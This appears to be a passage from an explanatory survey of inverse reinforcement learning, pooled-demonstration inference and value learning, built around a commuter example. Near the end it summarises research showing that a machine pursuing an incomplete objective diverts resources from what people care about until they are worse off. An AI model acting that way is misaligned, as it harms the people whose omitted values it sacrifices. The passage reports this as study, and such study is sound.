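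Their second approximation is *approximate Bayesian computation* (ABC), which accepts near matches. The observer chooses a measure of discrepancy between simulated and recorded summaries, and a tolerance ε. The approximate likelihood of a candidate is then the probability that its discrepancy is at most ε. If the discrepancy is zero only for identical data, setting ε to zero gives the exact likelihood. A larger ε produces more matches but discards some of the evidence:

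| What the observer tries to match | Chance with the park open | Chance with it closed | Evidence for a closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight trips of 12 minutes and two of 15 | 0.00025% | 30% | 120,000 to 1 |
| An average of exactly 12.6 minutes | 0.023% | 30% | 1,300 to 1 |
| An average within half a minute of 12.6 | 0.6% | 77% | 130 to 1 |

Both approximations require solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward, which can take hours. The researchers therefore test only a few hundred candidates and fit a smooth statistical surface through the results, which they also use to choose the next candidate to test. The method produces a distribution over rewards, which shows which parts of the answer remain uncertain.

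The same methods can be used to infer any unknown number in the simulator, including rewards and limits on what the agent can do.

### Step counts on a grid

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski first tested the methods on simulated agents travelling from a random cell on the edge of a square grid to a goal at its centre. The grid had two or three kinds of terrain, laid out as random walls, each with a different penalty. Every step also reduced the agent's reward by 0.05, and 5% of moves went astray. The observer knew the map but had to infer the terrain penalties after seeing only where each agent started and how many steps it took.

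To keep the exact method feasible, the comparison used grids of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 and left out paths of more than 12 steps. Over 30 repetitions, the exact method and the two approximations recovered the penalties about equally well, and all of them did better than random guesses. The exact method's running time rose steeply with grid size, but the approximations still recovered the penalties reliably on grids too large for the exact method.

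In a typical example with two kinds of terrain, the observer could infer the ratio of the penalties well from the step counts, but their scale remained uncertain. This is probably because the ratio affects many choices between terrains, while the scale matters only when the agent weighs a penalty against a longer walk. The true penalties were 0.33 and 0.67, equivalent to about 7 and 13 extra steps, and a small grid offers few detours that long. The observer could identify both penalties precisely on some grids and neither on others.

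These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents chose as the observer assumed, and the researchers picked evenly spaced penalties partly to make them easier to identify.

### Search times in a menu

The harder test used data from a study by Bailly and colleagues, in which 21 volunteers saw a word and had to click it in a menu of eight items or report that it wasn't there. A model by Chen and colleagues treats this task as a decision process in which a simulated user chooses where to look next, is penalised for every millisecond and gets a large reward for a correct answer. The simulated user's behaviour depends on limits such as the duration of a *fixation*, the pause in which the eye takes in an item. The researchers wanted to infer these limits from search times alone, then check the result against eye-tracking records.

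Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, first pooled all the menu search times. People took 0.92 seconds on average, but the model predicted 1.49 seconds with a fixation time of 400 milliseconds, taken from earlier research. ABC inferred a fixation time of 244 milliseconds, which lowered the prediction to 0.93 seconds. But when the word was missing from the menu, the fitted model took four to six times as long as people did. These searches made up only 10% of the total, and the model was too fast on the rest, so the errors cancelled out in the pooled average.

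The researchers then fitted the two kinds of search separately and added features to the model one at a time: a delay for selecting an item, some chance of remembering the whole menu, and the ability to read neighbouring items. Times are in milliseconds:

| | Time, word missing | Time, word present | Fixations, word missing | Fixations, word present | Inferred fixation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
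| People | 490 | 970 | 1.9 | 2.2 | – |
| Basic model | 1,500 | 770 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 210 |
| Adding a selection delay | 1,300 | 1,000 | about 6 | about 3 | 170 |
| Adding memory | 570 | 980 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 290 |
| Adding peripheral vision | 640 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 280 |

With the selection delay, the model's time for words that were present was within 3% of the true time, but the model still looked at about three items where people looked at two. The inferred fixation time also ranged from 170 to 290 milliseconds, depending on what else the model could do.

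Kangasrääsiö and Kaski later inferred a full distribution over three quantities in a similar model. The most probable values were a fixation time of 260 milliseconds, a selection delay of 50 milliseconds and an 80% chance of remembering the menu. With these values the model predicted the search times well but not the eye movements:

| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time, word missing | 430 ms | 470 ms |
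| Time, word present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Eye movements, word missing | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Eye movements, word present | 3.1 | 2.2 |

So a close fit to the summary did not confirm the behaviour behind it, because different combinations of looking and clicking can take about the same time. For example, three fixations of 260 milliseconds and a selection of 50 take 830 milliseconds. Two fixations of 280 and a selection of 290, the values from the last model in the earlier study, take 850.

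The inferred distribution revealed part of this problem. A longer fixation time could be offset by a shorter selection delay or a better memory, and the delay and memory estimates remained uncertain. But such a distribution covers only the possibilities within one model. Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, warn that when implausible parameter values fit the data, they may be compensating for a fault in the model's structure.

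### What the observer still has to know

The method depends on knowing the summary function. Suppose the phone starts its clock when the commuter unlocks the bicycle, a minute before setting off, and so reports an average of 13.6 minutes. An observer who takes this for riding time will conclude that the commuter used the ring road on at least 53% of days, when the true figure is 20%. If the phone reported each day's duration separately, the observer would notice the mistake, because no route takes 13 or 16 minutes. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest that an observer could estimate an unknown summary function if full paths are available for some of the data.

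They also assume that the agent behaves optimally. A perfect chooser who cared only about minutes would average 10 minutes if the park were open and 12 if it were closed, and could never average 12.6. Since the approximations need only simulated behaviour, an observer could replace the perfect chooser with a noisy or short-sighted one. But a coarse record offers little help in deciding which replacement is right:

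| Commuter | Park trips | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Barred from the park, β = 0.5 | 0% | 12.5 minutes |
| Considers only how to get onto each route, β = 0.5 | 4% | 12.4 minutes |
| Picks a route at random | 33% | 12.3 minutes |
| Slightly enjoys riding | 29% | 12.6 minutes |

Over ten trips, chance typically shifts the average by 0.4 minutes or more, so an average of 12.6 is consistent with all four. A much longer record would separate these particular averages, but a short-sighted commuter with a β of about 0.35 would still have the same average as the commuter who is barred from the park.

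Optimal behaviour may not be unique either. When Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues retrained their menu model with the same settings, it learned noticeably different search patterns. They concluded that several strategies were probably almost equally good. In that case, even the correct values for a person's limits don't determine where the person looks.

### Final states, game statistics and unrecorded reasons

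The coarsest summary of a trajectory may be its final state. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that enters a room where someone has been living. If a fragile vase stands unbroken where people often walk, the resident has probably been walking around it, so the robot should too. The researchers describe this as inference from summary data. Their algorithm adds up all the pasts that could have led to the present state, using the same kind of step-by-step shortcut that works for step counts.

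In small simulated rooms, the robot learned to avoid the vase and inferred from a basket of apples that it should harvest more. In another room, a battery was gone and a toy train was still running. The algorithm inferred that the resident wanted the train to run and also disliked batteries, because it could hardly distinguish the two preferences. It also failed to protect a vase far from any route the resident would have taken, because that vase would have survived whether or not the resident cared about it.

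Lindner and colleagues extended the approach to simulated robots with far too many possible pasts to add up. They trained a network to run the simulation backwards from the observed state and sample plausible pasts. In some cases the program could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot, such as one of a half-cheetah balancing on its front leg. The researchers note that a final state can't replace other evidence about what someone wants. A messy room doesn't show how tidy its owner would like it to be, because the owner may have been too busy to clean.

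Another line of work tries to avoid solving a new reinforcement learning problem for every candidate. Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data*, train a game-playing agent alongside a second network that tries to tell the agent's end-of-game statistics from those of human players. The agent earns more when its statistics pass for human. They used seven totals, such as shots fired and hits taken, from 25 people playing a strategy game. (Their method also tries to reproduce the variety among the players, a separate problem.)

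The trained agent matched the totals fairly closely, averaging 1.7 shots against the players' 1.9. None of the seven totals recorded who won, and the agent won 66% of its games while the players won 89% of theirs. On a new level, the agent won 56% and the players 91%. An earlier method that also used only these totals did much worse, winning 20% of games in the first comparison and 7% on the new level. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee little about the agent's overall behaviour, but argue that this matters less to game designers who mainly want to predict the statistics.

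Even a record of every action can lack the information the agent acted on. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data leave out blood pressure, standard IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

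Their method measures how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. It fits one reward to all the recorded behaviour, holds it constant, and then searches for the smallest adjustments to it for each patient that would explain the choices it doesn't already explain. In their experiments, the adjustments grew with the amount of relevant information the researchers had hidden, while hiding unimportant information made little difference.

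Suppose the fixed reward makes the river road 3 minutes better than the ring road for the commuter. The eight river trips then need no adjustment, while each of the two ring trips needs an adjustment of at least 3 minutes. A strong headwind along the river on those two mornings would be enough to explain it, but the method can't show that there was a headwind. It assumes that the commuter chose well, whereas an observer who trusted the log to be complete would count the same two trips as mistakes.

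## When the data mix many different agents

So far, one commuter has made every trip in the log. Suppose instead that an employer combines the logs of two commuters, Ana and Ben, and removes the names. Ana rides a cargo bike, which is banned in the park, and Ben rides an electric bike, which is banned on the river road. Both care only about minutes, with β = 0.5, and the routes take as long as before. In ten days, Ana makes eight river trips and two ring trips, while Ben makes nine park trips and one ring trip.

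Each log on its own is evidence that one route is closed to that commuter. Ana's log favours a closed park by about 120,000 to 1. Ben's favours a closed river road by only 19 to 1, because a cyclist with access to the park would usually skip the river road anyway. The *pooled data*, which treat both people's trips as if one person had made them, contain nine park trips, eight river trips and three ring trips. A hard constraint on any of these routes would make the pooled log impossible, so the observer infers no constraint, even though each commuter has one.

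A shared hard constraint must fit every demonstration, so pooled data can only support a ban on actions that nobody took. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* builds this rule into its search by considering only states that no expert visited. The rule is useful when everyone has the same constraint, which is why Kim and colleagues combine several tasks. But when constraints differ, one person's visit to a state rules it out as a constraint for everyone, including people who are forbidden to enter it.

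More cautious methods also fail here. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues let a learner use any mixture of the demonstrated policies, which would allow Ana to ride exactly as Ben does.

### A preference that belongs to nobody

Over a long period with equal numbers of trips, the model predicts these shares:

| | Park path | River road | Ring road |
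|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Ben | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Pooled | 46% | 41% | 13% |

A single Boltzmann-rational commuter could produce the pooled shares exactly. That commuter would prefer the park to the river road by the equivalent of only 0.2 minutes, although the park is 2 minutes quicker. The observer would conclude that the commuter dislikes the park as much as 1.8 extra minutes of riding, a dislike that neither Ana nor Ben has.

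The error matters if the city closes the park to everyone. The single-commuter model predicts that 76% of trips will then use the river road and 24% the ring road. But Ben can't use the river road, so he moves to the ring road, which gets 59% of all trips.

Separate, anonymous trips would not reveal the mistake, however many there were, because the single-commuter model fits their shares perfectly. Records that left out names but kept each person's week together could reveal it. Neither Ana nor Ben ever uses both the park and the river road in the same week. A single commuter with the pooled shares would use at most one of them in only 12% of five-day weeks, so a few weeks of these records would be strong evidence of two different people.

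### What group totals conceal

Social scientists call inferring individual behaviour from group figures *ecological inference*. The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in 1950 that it can be misleading, using figures from the 1930 US census. Immigrants were somewhat less literate than other residents, with a correlation of +0.12 across individuals between being born abroad and being illiterate. Across states, however, the share of residents born abroad had a correlation of −0.53 with the share who were illiterate, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

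Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953 that group figures set some limits on individual behaviour. Suppose 46% of a district's trips go through the park, and people with mountain bikes make 40% of all trips. Those people could be using the park on any share of their own trips, from none to all. But if they made 90% of all trips, they would have to be using it on between 40% and 51% of their own.

Economists found that adding up many consumers' demand loses a lot of information, even when they can see how the total responds to changing prices. A rational consumer's choices follow strict rules. One is that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could afford another should not switch to the other while the first is still affordable. Total demand doesn't have to follow this rule, even if every consumer does.

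In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that individual rationality guarantees only three general properties of total demand, measured net of what people already own. Total demand changes continuously with prices, it depends only on relative prices, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. Any formula with these properties matches the total demand of some population of perfectly rational consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods.

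So total demand alone can't reveal what individuals want, and it is unlikely to show that they are irrational. However, the proof involves choosing both what each consumer owns and what they want. Brown and Matzkin showed in 1996 that market data can contradict rational choice if the observer also knows each person's resources.

### Recovering varied tastes from market shares

With enough added structure, totals can reveal how much tastes vary. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes demonstrated this in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), using the prices, characteristics and national sales of cars in the United States from 1971 to 1990. In their model, a car's value to a buyer depends on its price and on characteristics such as size and power, with weights that vary from buyer to buyer. It also depends on a quality that buyers can see but the economists can't, and on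 a random Gumbel term like the one behind the Boltzmann formula. The estimation has four steps:

1. Guess how widely the weights vary among buyers.
2. Find the average appeal of each car that makes the predicted market shares equal the real ones. Only one set of values does this.
3. Work out how much of that appeal comes from price and characteristics, and treat the rest as unseen quality.
4. Adjust the guess until the unseen quality is unrelated to things that should not affect it, such as the characteristics of rival cars.

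The predictions changed greatly once the model allowed tastes to vary. When a car's price rises, some of its buyers choose another car and others buy no new car. A model with one set of tastes implied that about 90% of the buyers who gave up a car would buy no new one, mainly because most households don't buy a new car in a given year. With varied tastes, the figure was between 10% and 28% for a sample of car models. The single-taste model made the same kind of error as the one that sent Ben to the river road.

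To get this result, the economists assumed that the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, that each household buys at most one car, and that a car's unseen quality is unrelated to its other characteristics. They took the distribution of incomes from a separate survey. They also assumed that every household could choose any car on the market, so a ban like Ana's would appear in their estimates as a taste. Even if all these assumptions hold, the method gives only the distribution of tastes across buyers, not the tastes of any particular buyer.

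### Teachers who nearly agree

Pooling is easier to justify when everyone wants almost the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each teacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights are a common set plus random noise. Each teacher acts perfectly according to their own weights, and the learner tries to do well according to the common ones. The researchers support the assumption of common weights with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared moral rules to the rules of grammar, which people share but follow imperfectly.

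Their learner applies a standard IRL method to all the trajectories at once and matches the average features. They prove that, measured by the common reward, this does about as well as picking a teacher at random and copying them. With one sufficiently long trajectory from each teacher, it is enough to have

72 × d × ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (ε² × (1 − γ)²)

teachers, where d is the number of features, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose there are two features, γ is 0.9, δ is 5% and the acceptable error is 1, on a scale where total rewards can reach about 14. The formula then gives about 53,000 teachers. Fewer might do, and such numbers are not out of reach: Noothigattu and others had earlier built a system for ethical dilemmas with data from 1.3 million people.

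Copying a random teacher loses some of the common reward, because each teacher is slightly wrong about it. If the noise in each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected loss is at most proportional to d × σ. Adding teachers doesn't reduce this loss. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, even with infinitely many teachers.

Their proof uses a choice among three options, which could be routes that differ in scenery and shade:

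| | Scenery | Shade | Value if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| River road | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring road | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the common reward gives scenery and shade equal weight, the park is best. But noise makes some cyclists care mostly about scenery and others mostly about shade, and with the right amounts of each feature, a third of all the cyclists will take each route. The researchers then add two more features in the same pattern, except that a different route offers the balance. A population whose common reward concerned only the new features would also split into thirds, so it would behave identically to the first population even though a different route is best for it.

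This is a worst case, and Noothigattu and colleagues expect pooling to work well in practice. With only one state, as in a single choice of route, they can also recover the best option whenever the data determine it. But Ana and Ben don't fit the model, because a ban is not a small random change to a shared set of weights.

### Sorting demonstrations into groups

When agents differ more sharply, an observer can try to sort their trajectories into groups. Expectation-maximisation, described earlier for noisy recordings, can do this by alternating between estimating which group each trajectory belongs to and estimating each group's reward. Under the true models of Ana and Ben, for example, a ring trip is 71% likely to be Ana's, and a park trip must be Ben's.

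*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) credits Babes and colleagues with introducing this approach to IRL in 2011. Choi and Kim later removed the need to fix the number of groups in advance. The early method worked only with discrete states and a limited set of features. The dissertation adapts it to continuous data, such as healthcare and tutoring software records with hundreds of measurements.

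*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sorts trajectories into groups and infers a different constraint for each. The program judges each trajectory as a whole, because different agents often act alike at particular moments, as Ana and Ben do on the ring road. It learns how often each group visits each state and takes each action there, and assigns each trajectory to the best-fitting group. It then infers each group's constraint, trains a policy to obey it, and uses the new policies to improve the sorting.

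They tested the method on four simulated robots. Each robot came in two types, with limits on opposite sides of its starting point, so the pooled demonstrations covered both sides. The table shows how often the trained policies broke the limit for each type:

| Robot | One constraint for both types | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
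| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

Sorting removed the violations for two robots but left many for the others. The method still found the separate constraints when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the trajectories in the first round. They also ran a preliminary test on recorded motorway traffic, with one group of cars keeping at least 20 metres apart and another at least 40. The policies for the first group always kept the minimum distance, and those for the second mostly did.

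Sorting can show that two groups behave differently, but the observer still has to assume why. Qiao and colleagues take the reward as known and attribute the differences to constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* attributes them to preferences, under one set of constraints for everybody. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) attributes them to skill, by modelling each demonstrator's behaviour as a mixture of the same good and bad components in different proportions. These assumptions lead to different accounts of the two commuters:

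| What may differ between people | Ana, who avoids the park | Ben, who avoids the river road |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | May not use the park | May not use the river road |
| Preferences | Dislikes the park | Dislikes the river road |
| Skill | Chooses well if the river road is the good choice | Chooses well if the park is the good choice |

Only the top row is true, but all three can describe who takes which route. Someone who relied on the bottom row might try to teach Ana to use a path where her bike isn't allowed.

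### Reproducing the variety without sorting it

A designer who wants a realistic population may not need to know who belongs to which group. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues, who trained a game-playing agent on end-of-game totals, warn that standard IRL may average a pool of players into a style that no real player has. They therefore give their agent a new list of random numbers at the start of each game. The agent can learn to vary its play with the numbers, so that its games differ as much as people's do.

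The researchers measured the distance between the agent's distribution of totals and the players', where 0 means identical:

| | Training levels | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| New method without the random numbers | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| New method | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The random numbers helped, although all three versions were much less accurate on a new level. Even a perfect match to pooled data would not show how much of the variety comes from differences between people and how much from each person varying. A program that tossed a coin each morning and then rode like either Ana or Ben would match their pooled trips exactly. Two programs that each copied one of them would also match, but they would never take the cargo bike through the park, while the coin-tossing program sometimes would.

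### When agents affect one another

All these methods treat each agent's behaviour as separate from everyone else's. But in traffic and markets, what one agent does changes what is best for the others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study large populations of such interacting agents in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*. A *mean field game* simplifies the problem by assuming that agents are identical and respond only to the overall distribution of the population, called the mean field.

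An earlier method treated the whole population as one decision-maker that maximises the agents' average reward. Chen and colleagues show that this is valid only if the agents fully cooperate. Self-interested agents instead reach an *equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and the average reward may be below its maximum.

Suppose many cyclists choose between the river road, which always takes 12 minutes, and a narrow park path, which takes 10 + 4x minutes when a fraction x of them use it. If each wants the shortest trip, they will fill the path until it also takes 12 minutes, which happens when half of them use it. The average trip would be shortest, at 11.75 minutes, if only a quarter of them used the path.

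An observer who thinks that the cyclists are jointly minimising their average travel time must explain why so many use the park. The observer could explain it perfectly by supposing that cyclists get a pleasure worth 2 minutes from each park trip, although none of them do. If the river road then slowed to 13 minutes, the observer would expect 62.5% of cyclists to use the park, but 75% would.

Chen and colleagues avoid this error by looking for a reward under which each individual's behaviour is the best response to the population's. They tested both methods on five simulated populations of 100 agents. After inferring the rewards, they changed how the environment worked and measured how far the policies computed from each inferred reward were from the correct ones:

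| Simulation | Agents | Error using individual rewards | Error using population rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms investing in quality | Self-interested | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Spread of malware | Self-interested | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Self-interested | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Spread of a virus | Cooperative | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left-right game | Cooperative | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual method had a clear advantage in the investment simulation. The gap was also large for malware, but the population method's results there varied widely between runs. Large errors in the policy didn't always make the outcome much worse. In the investment simulation, the correct policy earned −35.1, compared with −35.5 for the individual method and −35.9 for the population method.

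The individual method assumes that all the agents have the same reward and have reached an equilibrium, so despite its name, it wouldn't infer separate rewards for Ana and Ben.

### When more people make the inference better

Pooling works well for a constraint that everyone shares. If five colleagues ride cargo bikes and each logs two days without using the park, their ten days are as strong evidence of a ban as Ana's ten. But a single park trip by a sixth colleague with an ordinary bicycle would rule out the constraint for the whole group.

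Differences in agents' preferences interfere less with inferring a constraint when all the agents share it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tested this with simulated experts crossing a grid. Some preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but none could enter water. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.91 for identifying the forbidden squares when it allowed for two sets of preferences, and 0.89 when it assumed only one. The difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions.

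More people can also help an observer infer a shared reward, especially if they do different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues assume a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. They prove that a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the feasible set of rewards if the demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody had used before and the limit on their shortfall is small relative to that time.

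That guarantee assumes that everyone has the same reward. If an observer overlooks the bans and assumes that Ana and Ben each choose within one minute of the best route, but Ana always takes the river road and Ben always takes the park, only rewards that value the two routes within a minute of each other fit both. A reward that makes all routes equal fits however much the demonstrators disagree, so the feasible set is never empty and the observer gets no warning that the rewards differ. The observer would infer that Ana and Ben are both nearly indifferent between the two routes, and observing more of their trips would not correct the error.

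## What this means for learning human values

The commuter's log illustrates, on a small scale, the proposal that machines should learn what people value from what they do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* bases a design for beneficial machines on three principles from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell relies on behaviour because people can't necessarily put their values into words, so nobody can write them into the machine beforehand.

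These principles leave open how the machine gets from behaviour to preferences. The simplest way is to infer a reward from records and then maximise it, which depends on four premises:

1. What people do reflects what they value.
2. A model of how people choose can separate their values from everything else that affects their behaviour.
3. The model can be approximate.
4. A machine can safely pursue the inferred values, even in situations the records don't cover.

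### Whether choices reveal values

In revealed preference theory, as Martins describes it, the economist starts from people's choices, checks whether they follow certain consistency rules, and works out which preferences would fit them. Hausman (2012) distinguishes two meanings of "preference" that the economist Amartya Sen found in this literature. A preference ranking may represent how much a person expects to benefit from each option, or only what the person chooses. A value-learning machine relies on both meanings, because it infers the ranking from choices and then acts as if the ranking measured what is good for people.

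Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma to show how behaviour and preference can differ. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If each cares only about their own sentence but keeps to a code against betrayal, neither confesses. An observer would wrongly infer that each cares about the other's sentence, because the code makes them behave as if they did.

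A rule of conduct can also make choices look inconsistent. Suppose the commuter takes a hire bike when the rack holds two identical ones, but walks when only one is left, to leave it for somebody else. No fixed ranking of riding and walking fits both choices. Sen later gave a similar example of a dinner guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the last one. A defender of revealed preference can reply that "taking the last bike" is a different option from "taking a bike". A single ranking can then fit both choices, but the observer has to know which circumstances matter to the commuter before inferring anything, because if every circumstance may count, no choice can contradict any other.

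### When a constraint passes for a wish

The philosopher Jon Elster described a different problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A person with an *adaptive preference* has stopped wanting something because it is unavailable. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has. Adaptation is unintentional, and typically works by making the unavailable option seem worse.

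Suppose the park has been closed for ten years, and the commuter, who once liked it, now thinks of it as dull and muddy. When it reopens, the commuter values a trip through it as if it took 6 minutes longer than it does. The park trip is worth −16, and with β = 0.5 the choice formula gives it 10% of trips, compared with 69% if the commuter cared only about minutes. An observer who starts recording on the day the park reopens will correctly infer that the commuter dislikes it. The data and the choice model are sound, and the option is now available. But the old constraint produced this dislike, which may fade after a few rides.

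The methods for telling inability from unwillingness don't settle this case, because the commuter really is unwilling. More of the commuter's history would help, especially records from before the closure. Even then, somebody has to decide whether the machine should serve the taste the commuter has now or the one they would have had with more options. Serving the present taste lets past deprivation determine what people get in future. Overriding it means telling people they don't know what they want, and many people who have adapted to a limit, such as a disability or a quiet town, would reasonably object.

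### Separating values from mistakes

Even if behaviour reflects values, it also reflects errors, and a machine has to tell them apart. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano removes every practical obstacle by supposing that the machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, which Christiano considers a wide open problem.

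The difficulty arises when a machine is supposed to do better than the people it learns from. A perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets the machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can tell what to copy and what to correct. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because models are usually tested on how well they predict, and prediction doesn't show which part of a decision was a mistake. The earlier theorem about planners and rewards is a formal version of this point.

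For example, an excellent predictive model of the commuter forecasts eight river trips and two ring trips every ten days. The forecast is equally accurate whether the commuter takes the ring by mistake or for a change of scenery. If the ring trips are mistakes, an assistant should recommend the river every day, which would cut the average trip from 12.6 minutes to 12. If the commuter wants the change of scenery, the same recommendation would make their life slightly worse.

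Christiano accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow tasks where people behave almost rationally. One of his examples is driving from one place to another, and the Google Maps project that Rawat and Rust describe is a success of this kind. He doubts the approach extends to designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain. He also thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it. His argument is weaker for a machine that only needs to match an expert, because imitation is good enough for that.

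### What an approximate model gets wrong

Skalse and Abate proved that even a slightly wrong model of choice can badly distort the inferred reward. Steinhardt and Evans sort the likely errors by whether the observer misunderstands the person's actions, information or long-term plans.

Records often don't show actions directly. In a video of two pilots, a nod or a nudge of the controls may matter more than anything easy to see. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the observer has to decide whether the blow was an action that reveals the pilot's values. When software labels the actions in a video, its labels settle that question automatically, and the inference method can't check them because it has no data on the pilot's mental state.

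Missing information causes simpler mistakes. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, then walks home. An observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they like walking and have no interest in coffee.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, each day of delay carries a tiny penalty, and finishing brings a reward of R. A good planner would do the work on the first day if R is above 1, and never otherwise. So when Alice relaxes on the first day, an observer who assumes she plans well concludes that R is below 1.

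Now suppose Alice discounts hyperbolically, so that anything t days away counts for 1 ÷ (1 + t) of its full value, and that the reward arrives on day ten no matter which day she does the work. A cost of 1 tomorrow feels like 0.5 today. Waiting a day doesn't delay the reward, so on each of the first eight days she prefers to start tomorrow. On the ninth she can't put the work off any longer. The reward, now one day away, counts for half, so she works if R is above 2. We would therefore expect eight idle days from either a good planner with R = 0.5 or a procrastinator with R = 10.

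Steinhardt and Evans simulated this inference with two models, both of which allowed for random error. After Alice had been idle for six days, the model that assumed good planning assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the task than about the effort. When she finished on the last day, its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to random error. The model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The first model's estimate would have done the most harm if somebody had acted on it during the week, perhaps by cancelling the task.

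Long-term plans also make predictive accuracy, the usual check on a model, less reliable. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boredom predicts 99 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it is wrong about two rest days along the way, it scores 98, which is lower than the model that gets the person's motive wrong. One objection is that a person working towards a goal behaves differently in detail from a person enjoying the work, so finer predictions would favour the right model. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable, but they note that similar reasoning has failed before. Linguists expected models based on grammatical trees to predict text better than models that treat it as a plain sequence of words, but the sequence models predicted it better.

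How much an error matters also depends on what the machine does with the inferred reward. Predicting next week's commute uses the reward only where there are data, whereas maximising it leads the machine to look for whatever scores highest, including options that nobody in the records had. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a machine with limited resources and an objective that leaves out some of the things people care about. Under fairly general conditions, the machine takes resources from the omitted things to increase the ones it counts, until people are worse off than before it started. A planning system that has learned from commuting logs only that cyclists like short trips would spend the whole cycling budget on speed, leaving nothing for street lighting.

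### Learning from ratings

Developers of chatbots rely on a more direct kind of behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. A program fits a score to each answer so that the scores explain the choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The usual assumption is that raters are Boltzmann-rational, with

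P(a chosen over b) = exp(u(a)) ÷ (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))),

where u is the value of an answer to the rater. This is the commuter's choice formula with two options and β included in u.

The formula uses the same u for everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what the program learns when choices depend on *hidden context*, which is information missing from its data, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that the program then ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

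The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. When the program has found the best-fitting scores, no small change to any score improves the fit. Setting the slope of the fit to zero for answer a gives

sum over c of P̂(a beats c) = sum over c of P(a beats c),

where P̂ is the share the fitted scores predict, P is the share in the data, and c runs over all the other answers. (A small penalty on large scores adds a term to the left-hand side but doesn't affect the argument.) Now suppose that a has a higher Borda count than b but its score is no higher. An answer with a lower or equal score can't have a higher total of predicted wins, so the left-hand side for a is at most the left-hand side for b. But the right-hand side for a is larger, which is a contradiction. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the Borda counts.

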